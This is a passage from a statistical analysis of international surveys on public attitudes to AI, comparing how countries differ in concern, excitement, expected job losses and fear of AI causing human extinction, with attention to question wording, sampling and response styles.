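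Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it. In the median country 81% had, so about a fifth of adults there were not asked. Where awareness is low, this filter can considerably change what a result means. If half of a country's adults have heard of AI and 60% of those expect it to improve their lives, a headline can truthfully report a majority of "adults aware of AI", but only 30% of all adults have said they expect an improvement.

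People were more optimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on their countries. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected a positive effect on their country in only 18.

Gallup also found what it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". People who use AI tend to trust it more and worry less, but wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more worried. Both can be true if countries differ in how worried their users and non-users are. Suppose 60% of people in one country use AI daily, and 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, for a total of 48%. In another country, 30% use it daily, and 20% of users and 40% of non-users are worried, for a total of 34%. The share of people who are worried is 20 points lower among users than non-users in each country, but it is higher overall in the country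 with more users.

### Pew's choice between concern and excitement

Unlike the question Gallup dropped, Pew's has a middle option. For its 2025 study, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and took the American answers from its June survey.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. This share was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, followed by India, at 19%. Older people, women, people with less education and those who used the internet less were more likely to be concerned.

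Countries with low concern about AI were not necessarily excited about it. Israel had the largest share of mainly excited people, at 29%, followed by South Korea and Sweden at 22% and Nigeria at 20%, according to Gondola, a news site. Canada had the smallest, at 9%. South Korea was 34 points below the United States on concern but only 12 points above it on excitement, and most South Koreans were neither mainly concerned nor mainly excited.

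Pew repeated the question between February and June 2026 in a larger survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. The shares of people more concerned than excited were highest in Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%), according to a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

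More people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in Israel (29% excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Even with this lead, it would be a stretch to call Bangladesh hopeful. Only 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so more than 80% either felt both equally or didn't give an opinion.

In the same survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country surveyed. Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%). Yet Australians were the most concerned public in the survey, and Koreans were among the least concerned. Answers to the Pew question on concern and excitement therefore don't simply reflect how much harm people expect. If Koreans can expect net job losses without feeling mainly concerned, we can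 infer very little from their low score about whether they expect something worse.

Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Much of the optimism in poorer countries therefore coexists with pessimism about who will benefit.

### What happens without a middle option

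A survey for Google found much more hopeful results. Ipsos (2026), a research company, interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries in September and October 2025. According to Google's summary, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Google's study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved*, 53% were more excited about AI's possibilities and 46% were more concerned about its risks. These figures add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as feeling both equally.

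The lack of a middle option in Google's survey can't easily explain the whole difference from Pew's results. Pew's 2025 medians, treated as one public, are 34% concerned, 42% in the middle and 16% excited. If the people in the middle had to choose and split evenly, 55% would be concerned and 37% excited. The excited share would reach Google's 53% only if nearly nine in ten of the people in the middle (37 of the 42 points) chose excitement.

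The two surveys also covered different countries, and Google's reached only people who are online. The wording may matter too. Pew asks about AI in daily life, while the Google survey asked people to weigh AI's "possibilities" against its "risks", and the word "possibilities" can prompt people to imagine benefits such as cures for diseases. According to the same summary, 66% of Google's respondents thought workers were likely to benefit from AI. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that people in nearly every country expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Perhaps Google's respondents were thinking of workers who keep their jobs.

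American surveys show a similar effect. Roser compared five of them and found that only 9% chose the positive answer in each of Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle answer. More Americans were negative than positive in all five, so wording changes only the size of that lead, at least in the United States.

### Excited and nervous at the same time

Ipsos' annual AI Monitor survey asks respondents separately whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and make them nervous, so they can report both feelings. The fifth wave covered 32 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, and that increasingly the same people feel both. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America.

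Agreement with the two statements has to be read separately. If 70% of a country's people are excited and 60% are nervous, at least 30% are both, and the country would rank high for both excitement and nervousness. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share would give +10 points, the same as in a country where 25% are excited, 15% are nervous and most people are neither.

In the 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 83% of people believed AI would bring benefits and 79% had concerns about its risks, according to The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast. At least 62% must therefore have held both views. About two in five said they had already experienced negative outcomes from AI, so many of the concerns were probably about ordinary harms.

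The same study found that people in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced ones and have had more training in it. About half of people in emerging economies had received some AI training, compared with less than a third in advanced economies. Reported use reached 92% in India and Nigeria. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that across all the countries, 66% said they regularly and intentionally used AI, but about half felt they didn't understand it or know when it was being used.

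People can also expect AI to change their lives without being hopeful about it. In the AI Monitor's 2025 wave, more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI. Someone could agree with that because they expect to lose their job to AI or because they expect AI to cure a parent's illness.

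### Countries where the surveys disagree

The table lists Pew's 2026 results alongside findings from other surveys. "Job losses" means people expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The GZERO Media (2026) rankings come from a June poll by Public First, which asked whether AI would make society better or worse.

| Country | Pew's 2026 survey, in АПН's summary | Other surveys |
|---|---|---|
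| United States | 52% more concerned than excited; 71% expect job losses | Negative feelings outnumber positive ones (Gault) |
| Canada | 50% more concerned than excited; 61% expect job losses | Near the top for worry (Gault) |
| Britain | 61% expect job losses | Near the top for worry (Gault) |
| Australia | 53% more concerned than excited; 76% expect job losses | More negative than Western Europe (YouGov) |
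| France | 60% expect job losses | 27% "concerned", the highest of 17 markets (YouGov) |
| Germany | – | Fifth most negative (GZERO Media) |
| Japan | Concern growing among the young | Comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery (Bautista and colleagues) |
| South Korea | 21% more excited than concerned; 76% expect job losses | Comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery (Bautista and colleagues) |
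| India | – | 19% more concerned than excited in 2025 (Axios); third most positive (GZERO Media) |
| Indonesia | – | 34% "cautious", the highest of 17 markets (YouGov); over 80% expect profound change (Stanford HAI) |
| Nigeria | 25% more excited than concerned; 26% expect job losses | Most positive (GZERO Media) |
| Brazil | 52% more concerned than excited | Fourth most positive (GZERO Media) |

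The surveys conflict most clearly on Brazil, which is among the most concerned countries in both of Pew's surveys and among the most positive in the Public First poll. Brazilians may be uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect it to benefit society overall, or Pew and Public First may have reached different groups of Brazilians. Brazil's results can therefore be cited for or against the claim that worry is confined to rich countries, depending on the poll.

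Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos, Pew and the Melbourne study. But when YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade, Indonesians were the most likely to say "cautious", just ahead of Poles at 33%. The French, Americans and British were the most likely to say "concerned". People can be both cautious and hopeful, so the Indonesian result is at most a weak exception to Southeast Asian optimism.

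### How strong the regional pattern is

Optimism about AI in Asia and optimism in lower-income countries are separate patterns, although people often conflate them. South Korea and Japan are rich, so low income can't explain why people there seem relaxed about AI in some surveys. People in Nigeria and Ghana are also hopeful, which shows that the optimism isn't limited to Asia. The surveys support both patterns reasonably well, but each has important exceptions.

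In 2024, the International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about three uses of technology. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report that about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing surgery. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three. Americans were more concerned than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery.

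In the lower-income and middle-income places of Egypt, Palestine and Brazil, people are worried about AI by at least one measure. Among rich countries, Israel and Sweden had some of the largest shares of people who were mainly excited about AI in 2025. Pew did not survey China that year, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on Asia.

Even within the West, YouGov found that people in English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Other polls complicate this pattern. Pew found Italians as concerned as Americans in 2025, and Public First found the French more negative than the British. Language alone can't explain the pattern either, because Nigeria and Ghana also use English as an official language.

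All these comparisons can make countries seem more uniform than they are. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the rest is between people in the same country. Suppose the share is 6%, attitudes roughly follow a bell curve, and one country is a standard deviation more worried than the average country while another is a standard deviation less worried. A randomly chosen person from the first country would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ.

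This is compatible with Pew's 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. Those two countries are the extremes of 25, and most of the others lie much closer together. If the share of mainly concerned people varies between countries with a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is typical for that range, then country accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in who is mainly concerned:

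$$\frac{0.09^2}{0.34 \times 0.66} \approx 0.036$$

The ratio divides the variance between countries by the total variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for 34% of people. A person's country therefore predicts poorly whether they worry about AI, even though the national averages differ a lot.

Some respondents to these surveys also raise the fear of losing control of AI without being prompted. GZERO Media reports that many respondents to the Public First poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This fear is closer to worry about catastrophe than anything in the questions about excitement and nervousness, but open-ended answers can't show how many of the people who mentioned something else also share it.

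### Whether the regions are moving apart

Ipsos says that attitudes toward AI haven't shifted much since a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT. The repeated surveys don't clearly support GZERO Media's description of a growing gap between countries, or the subtitle of Ipsos's 2026 report, *The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens*.

Hope and nervousness have also both risen. In the AI Monitor, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% by 2025, and the share who said the products made them nervous rose to 52%, according to Stanford HAI. These are averages across all the countries, so the two increases could have happened in the same regions or in different ones, which would mean a growing divide. Malaysia had the largest increase in the share of people expecting AI to change their lives profoundly. That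 would widen the gap between Southeast Asia and the West in how much change people expect from AI, but not necessarily in how they feel about it.

In the United States, worry about AI has clearly grown over five years. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% by the summer of 2025. It was 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults, but that last increase is small enough to be chance.

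Pew's two international surveys are the best test of recent change, though they are only about a year apart. In 2025, the United States and South Korea were 34 points apart on concern. In 2026, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned. The Korean share was below 21%, because fewer Koreans were mainly concerned than mainly excited (21%). The gap was therefore more than 31 points, so it may have shrunk slightly, grown or stayed the same. Nigeria and the United States may be diverging, since the mainly excited share rose from 20% to 25% in Nigeria and slipped from 10% to 9% in the United States. With national samples of ordinary size, however, a 5-point change in one country is barely large enough to take seriously.

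АПН reports that where concern has grown in recent years, the increase has come from young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The inclusion of Japan and Brazil shows that the rise is not limited to Western countries. Older people are still more concerned than the young in most places, so part of the apparent change in national mood is young people's concern approaching that of older people.

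## Surveys outside the United States that ask about catastrophe

Worry about AI catastrophe seems about as common in Britain as in the United States. In December 2025, 75% of British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

There is less evidence from continental Europe. Most of the evidence from Asia, Africa and Latin America comes from questions about hope and nervousness, which don't measure views on extinction.

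### British and American answers compared

Americans seem to worry more intensely than Britons. In YouGov's British poll, 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned, compared with 38% and 35% in Quinnipiac's American poll. YouGov interviewed 1,287 people. If Quinnipiac's sample was about as large, the margin of error on the 9-point difference in "very concerned" is about 3.6 points before allowing for weighting. But Quinnipiac polled just after the warnings of September 2026 and YouGov polled nine months before them, so timing may explain the difference rather than country.

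The two questions also differ in wording. A "threat to humanity" is vaguer than a threat to human survival, and some Britons may have been thinking of mass unemployment or a loss of human dignity. The British 75% is even less comparable with the 45% of Americans who told YouGov in spring 2026 that they were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Both figures come from YouGov, but the 30-point gap probably comes mostly from the wording, since American figures also reach the seventies when the question is looser.

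Britons worry about AI but also use it a good deal. YouGov found that 34% of British adults used AI frequently and 25% occasionally. Yet 72% said they would never trust it to act on their behalf without their approval of each action, and 62% would never trust it to operate a vehicle without human oversight. People who want this much control over AI presumably would not want it to run a country, though these questions did not measure fear of an AI takeover.

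Only a minority of Britons seem to think AI is good for humanity. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* draws on an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, in which 30% of men and 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity.

On September 10, 2026, YouGov asked Britons a more explicit question: whether AI ending all human life is a "realistic" or an "unrealistic" prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The timing matters when interpreting the answers, because by then a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. YouGov summed up the British mood that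 week in the title *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, though "impact" covers jobs as well as survival.

Asking whether extinction is "realistic" is different from asking whether it is "likely" or whether people are "concerned" about it. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would probably call extinction realistic, but wouldn't call it likely. Someone else might call it realistic at 1%, meaning only that it isn't science fiction.

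The closest American question by date is YouGov's from the same month, which measured concern rather than likelihood. Among respondents, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity.

American questions about likelihood are closer in meaning, but their results differ widely. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Android Central covered an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo under the headline "Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day." In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, at least 11% must have considered both likely.

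Those two beliefs are compatible, because people could use an AI that isn't very intelligent to build a very dangerous weapon. But some respondents may have called an outcome likely just because they couldn't rule it out. American results range from 27% to a majority, so there is no obvious one to compare with a British percentage for "realistic", and a writer could make Britain look calmer or more alarmed by choosing a different American result.

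### How British worry grew before 2024

YouGov regularly gives Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and lets them pick up to three. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, about 17% picked robots or AI. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*, this was 10 points more than a year earlier, which implies around 7% in 2022.

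YouGov also found that 64% of Britons in 2023 wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from about 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Similar shares wanted plans for meteorites (62%) and for volcanic eruptions or tsunamis (64%), but many more wanted plans for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). This is a question about policy, and respondents can easily support planning for every threat. The rise is still informative because that tendency would have affected the 2016 answers too.

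In late 2023, during the week Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. The result had barely changed since YouGov's previous survey on the question, despite much coverage of a possible catastrophe.

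### What people say without a list

A closed question can prompt people to think of AI by listing it as an answer. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey that used an open question. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran on Prolific from July 31 to August 2, 2024.

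An AI model sorted the answers into categories such as climate change, pandemics and AI, and then checked its sorting. People reviewed and corrected the results by hand. Elsey and Moss weighted the sample to match British adults on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI, with a margin of error of at least 1.5 points. The table compares their results with those from YouGov's list.

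| Cause of extinction | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 17% | 9% |

People named climate change, pandemics and asteroids more often when they had to think of causes themselves than when they chose from a list. They named nuclear weapons less often, but only because many wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. War of any kind, including weapons of mass destruction, reached 75%. Once those answers are taken into account, AI is the only cause in the table that people named less often without a list.

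The effect of the list is probably larger than the difference between 17% and 9%. About 90% of the British respondents who were given a blank space named exactly three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. If YouGov's respondents had made a third pick in the same proportions, AI's share would have risen from 17% to about 25%. That is an upper estimate, because people tend to pick their main worries first, but it suggests that many Britons accept that AI could end humanity only after someone mentions it.

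Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible when prompted, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly. The first seems more likely, because filling in an anonymous online form isn't very embarrassing and some respondents were willing to name aliens or the judgment of God as a cause.

The question measures how readily AI comes to mind as one of the worst threats, not how probable people think extinction is. Respondents could give only three answers, so the other 91% may include people who consider AI dangerous but think nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more so. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%.

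In Britain, voters for Reform UK, a party on the right, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss are cautious about this result and suggest that Reform voters had more space left because they named climate change less often. That can explain only a little of the difference. If 70% of Labour voters and 40% of Reform voters named climate change, they would have an average of 2.3 and 2.6 of their three spaces left. If AI took 4% of the remaining spaces in each group, about 9.2% of Labour voters and 10.4% of Reform voters would name it, a difference of roughly one point.

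Cues from the party don't explain the result well either, since Reform's manifesto stood out for not raising concerns about AI. The result may be due to chance. If it is real, worry about extinction leaned right in this British survey while it was shifting left in YouGov's American polling.

### Dutch and American answers to the same open question

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Elsey and Moss, about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans named AI. If each sample had about 300 people, the margin of error on this 4-point difference is about 4.6 points, so the two publics may have been equally aware of the danger. The Dutch were not clearly less aware, even though English isn't their first language and most of the companies building advanced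 AI are American.

The Observatory has repeated the question in the United States, each time with about 300 adults from Prolific. Otto, writing for the Observatory, reports that the share naming AI went from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The latest rise, 9 points, is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points.

Otto calls this a rough method because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. Otto also doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. But careless answers should affect every wave, so they can hardly explain why the share more than tripled. A change in who uses Prolific might explain part of the increase, since people who earn money online have watched AI affect that kind of work.

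The American wave of April 2024 is the best match for the British survey that summer. The figure was 15% for Americans and 9% for Britons, a difference slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 4 points before allowing for weighting. But the Observatory's American survey counted "computers" as AI, while Elsey and Moss's British survey had a separate category for technology in general, which would have lowered the British figure somewhat. The American samples also weren't designed to represent the country.

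So Britons may have been slightly less likely than Americans to think of AI unprompted in 2024. If their awareness has risen as fast as Americans' since then, the 9% figure is well out of date.

### The five-country survey and continental Europe

The largest survey on loss of control that includes continental Europe is *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to push for responsible AI. It surveyed more than 10,000 people in June 2025, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, who later tested which messages would make Americans act, give the fullest account of the method.

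They write that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI is steady at around 60% in various polls, and cite this survey and a 2023 British government survey. The two surveys are weak evidence that the level is steady, because the earlier one covered only Britain and this one covered five countries. Concern could have risen in Britain while lower concern in another country held the five-country average down.

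Pooled results still put a limit on how English-speaking the worry can be. If the average over five equally sized national samples was 60%, the five national percentages add up to 300. Had every single American and Briton been concerned, the French, German and Polish figures would still have to average 33%. If Americans and Britons were at the 73% and 75% that Quinnipiac and YouGov found with their own wordings, the other three countries would average

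$$\frac{300 - 73 - 75}{3} \approx 51\%$$

The true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, since "around 60%" is approximate and the wordings differ. But concern about loss of control must have been common in continental Europe.

In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, so loss of control worried roughly as many people as these more familiar problems. This is some evidence against the idea that people can't relate to extinction, which is part of the case Trippenbach and colleagues make for dropping it from public campaigns. Their argument about whether people will act is stronger. They note that the public considers AI catastrophe unlikely, and people in the five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

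Seismic also sorted its respondents into types that cross national borders. Respondents placed themselves between the two opposing statements in each of 15 pairs. Seismic condensed the 15 answers into fewer dimensions, each combining questions that people tend to answer alike. The first three dimensions captured 49% of the variation. Seismic then fitted 20 overlapping clusters to the dimensions and assigned each person to the most probable one.

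As an example of the last step, suppose cluster A contains 10% of people and cluster B 5%, and one woman's answers are four times as likely from a member of B as from a member of A. Multiplying gives odds of 0.05 × 4 to 0.10 × 1, or two to one in favor of B. If no other cluster fits, she goes into B, although she has a one-third chance of belonging in A.

Seismic singled out five of the 20 groups because they were more worried about some aspect of AI or more exposed to it at work, and also more likely to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians", as audiences for campaigns. The groups can help campaigners choose an audience, but they can't show that one country is more afraid than another. With 20 groups and 10,000 people, an average group has about 100 members in each country, which gives percentages a margin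 of error of about 10 points. Seismic also chose the five groups partly because they were worried, so the worry found in them is partly a result of how they were selected.

Other European results are about harm short of catastrophe. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or answered "don't know". A catastrophe question without a "not sure" option would push many of these people to choose a side, so European results may depend on the answer options even more than American ones do.

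Social Europe also finds that left-wing hostility to AI is Anglo-American rather than European. If fear of extinction follows the same pattern, the American left's growing worry may have more to do with the politics of AI in America than with left-wing ideas. It may not follow that pattern, though, because dislike of AI and fear of catastrophe diverged among Americans in early 2026.

### AI on the list of extinction causes in Western countries

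In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries how they felt about AI and what was likely to cause human extinction. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that people in the English-speaking countries were more negative in all 17 areas of life surveyed, but that AI ranked low on the list of likely causes of extinction.

In the American part of YouGov's poll, respondents most often picked nuclear war (55%), followed by climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). Only 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked robots or AI. The British figures from 2023 were similar, with 55% picking nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% a pandemic and about 17% AI. This is the one question that YouGov has asked both publics in nearly the same form, though the two polls were two years apart.

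Australians are among the publics with more negative general feelings about AI, and they were among the most concerned in Pew's surveys. Even so, they did not rank AI as a leading potential cause of human extinction in YouGov's poll. As in Britain, people can be pessimistic about what AI will do to work, news and relationships and still expect nuclear war to be the cause if humans do go extinct.

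### Whether hopeful countries fear catastrophe less

People can be optimistic about AI and still fear losing control of it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, finds that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. That difference is not good evidence that fear of catastrophe is Western.

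A fair test needs surveys that put the same two questions, one about hope and one about catastrophe, to people in many countries. Researchers could then calculate the correlation $r$ between the national averages and check it against chance with

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of countries. The number of people interviewed hardly matters here, because each country counts as a single observation. With nine countries, as in YouGov's Western comparison, only a correlation stronger than about 0.67 in either direction would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five countries, as in Seismic's survey, it would have to exceed 0.88. With the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, 0.40 would be enough.

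A correlation among Western countries would also be poor evidence about other countries. The nine countries in YouGov's comparison are all fairly rich and many share the same news, so public hopes for AI differ much less among them than between Nigeria and the United States.

For now, there are only a few pairs and averages to go on:

| Publics compared | Hope or general worry | Catastrophe | What the comparison suggests |
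|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and United States | AI already harms society: 46% and 50% (Social Europe) | Threat to humanity or human survival: 75% and 73% (YouGov; Quinnipiac) | Similar on both |
| Netherlands and United States | Feelings mostly positive in the Netherlands, mostly negative in the United States (Gault) | Named AI as a cause of extinction: 11% and 7% (Elsey and Moss) | More positive, but no less aware of the risk |
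| Five countries pooled | Confident that AI will benefit humanity: 31% (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Concerned about loss of control: around 60% (Trippenbach and colleagues) | No comparison between countries |

The Dutch case is mild evidence against the assumption, but the two measurements are several years apart, and Gallup also found the Dutch near the top for worry. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

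The British and American results fit the assumption, but only because the two countries are alike in everything the surveys measured. People in both are pessimistic about AI in general and worry about catastrophe. A catastrophe figure from a country that is hopeful about AI, whether low or high, would help test the assumption.

### Where the catastrophe figures are missing

None of the percentages above for extinction, threats to humanity or loss of control comes from China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil or any African country. Pollsters there may well have asked about these risks, perhaps in surveys not published in English. Without their results for comparison, the British and American figures show that worry about catastrophe exists in the West, but not that it is particular to the West.

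Even large international studies can leave gaps. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech* describes itself as the most comprehensive international study of opinion on these topics to date, but the societies it covers are Western. UKTN's *The UK leads the world in AI scepticism* (2026) reports considerable British opposition to building superintelligence, meaning AI that massively surpasses human abilities. Ranking Britain against the world on fear of superintelligence would require surveys in other countries that ask about superintelligence rather than about chatbots and jobs.

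The best hint from outside the West comes from Public First's June 2026 poll. According to GZERO Media, the countries surveyed included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, along with Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Many respondents wrote, unprompted, about AI taking control, but they could have been mostly in Europe and North America. A count by country would be an unusually good test of whether optimism about AI and fear of catastrophe are separate, because respondents chose their own words and the same poll asked whether AI would make society better or worse. If Nigerians, the most positive public in the poll, mentioned loss of control as often as Germans, the two would clearly be separate.

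China is missing from that list, and Pew didn't survey it in 2025. It is the only country besides the United States with several leading AI companies, so its public's opinion is the largest unknown.

The Munich Security Index asks people in several Western and non-Western countries to rate a list of risks that includes AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues ask people around the world about their hopes and fears for AI. A high rating for AI in the Munich index would not by itself show fear of extinction, because respondents might be thinking of unemployment or disinformation. Online participants in India or Nigeria are also likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population.

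Pew Research Center showed how to avoid the second problem in 2025, when it interviewed people by phone in countries such as Japan and South Korea and face to face in others, including Argentina, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Adding one question about human survival to a survey like that, with "not sure" among the answers, would give the first directly comparable figures for many of these countries. Pew already asks about concern and excitement, so researchers could also check whether people in hopeful countries fear catastrophe less.

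## Why countries differ, and how far the differences can be trusted

In the spring of 2025, only 46% of Indian adults told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read even a little about AI. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 82% of Indian respondents said they had a good understanding of it. The questions differ, and there was a year of news between the surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who answered. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, while Ipsos surveys people mostly online and warns in its method notes that its samples in many lower-income countries are more urban, more educated or richer than the population. Results from those countries are best read as the views of their more "connected" people.

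### Who gets into the sample

Other international figures come from similar groups. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) covers adults who use the internet and reports that most consumers in Asia-Pacific use tools like ChatGPT, compared with just under half in the United States. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), an article about a survey of 40,000 consumers, ranks India as the country most engaged with AI, followed by Ecuador and China. India can rank first even though a third of Indians have never heard of AI, provided the Indians surveyed are keen users.

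An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of a country's adults are connected city dwellers, of whom 20% worry about AI, and the other 70% are less connected, of whom 45% worry. An online panel recruits 1,000 people, and 800 of them are connected. Its raw figure for worry is

$$0.80 \times 20\% + 0.20 \times 45\% = 25\%$$

If the pollster reweights the two groups to their true shares of the population, the figure becomes

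$$0.30 \times 20\% + 0.70 \times 45\% = 37.5\%$$

The correction moves the country from calmer than most to more worried than most, although nobody's opinion has changed. It also raises the margin of error from about 3 points to 5, because the 200 less connected people now account for 70% of the result, which makes the sample only about as precise as a random sample of 390.

Reweighting also assumes that less connected people who join an online panel think like those who don't, but farmers who fill in web surveys, for example, are unusual among farmers. If only 30% of the panel's 200 less connected members were worried, the reweighted figure would be 27%, still about 10 points too low, and researchers could not detect the error from the data.

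The direction of the error depends on the question. People with less education are generally more concerned than excited about AI, so an online panel in a poor country will probably understate concern. But in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, according to *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), TechSpot's account of Pew's 37-country survey. Much of that difference arises because people with less money and schooling are more often unsure. The same online panel could therefore make people in a country seem less worried about AI in daily life, and more pessimistic about jobs, than they are.

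Face-to-face surveys reach more of the population, but many of the people they reach have no opinion. In Pew's 2025 results for India, 19% were mainly concerned, 39% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The other 26% gave no answer, compared with about 20% in Nigeria and Turkey and about 1% in South Korea. Among Indians who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, so India's low level of concern partly reflects missing answers.

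### Answering habits and translation

Cultures differ in response style, meaning habits such as agreeing with statements or choosing extreme answers, whatever the subject. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much response style or translation shifts answers about AI. But the published results do limit how much of the difference between countries some of these habits could explain.

One such habit is choosing the middle option. In Pew's 2025 survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese said they were equally concerned and excited, compared with 38% of Americans. If Koreans had chosen the middle only as often as Americans, and the extra 23 points had split between concern and excitement in the proportions Koreans actually chose, Korean concern would have been about 26% instead of 16%. Even if all 23 points had gone to concern, it would have reached only 39%, compared with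 50% for Americans. This habit alone therefore can't explain why Koreans seem so much calmer than Americans.

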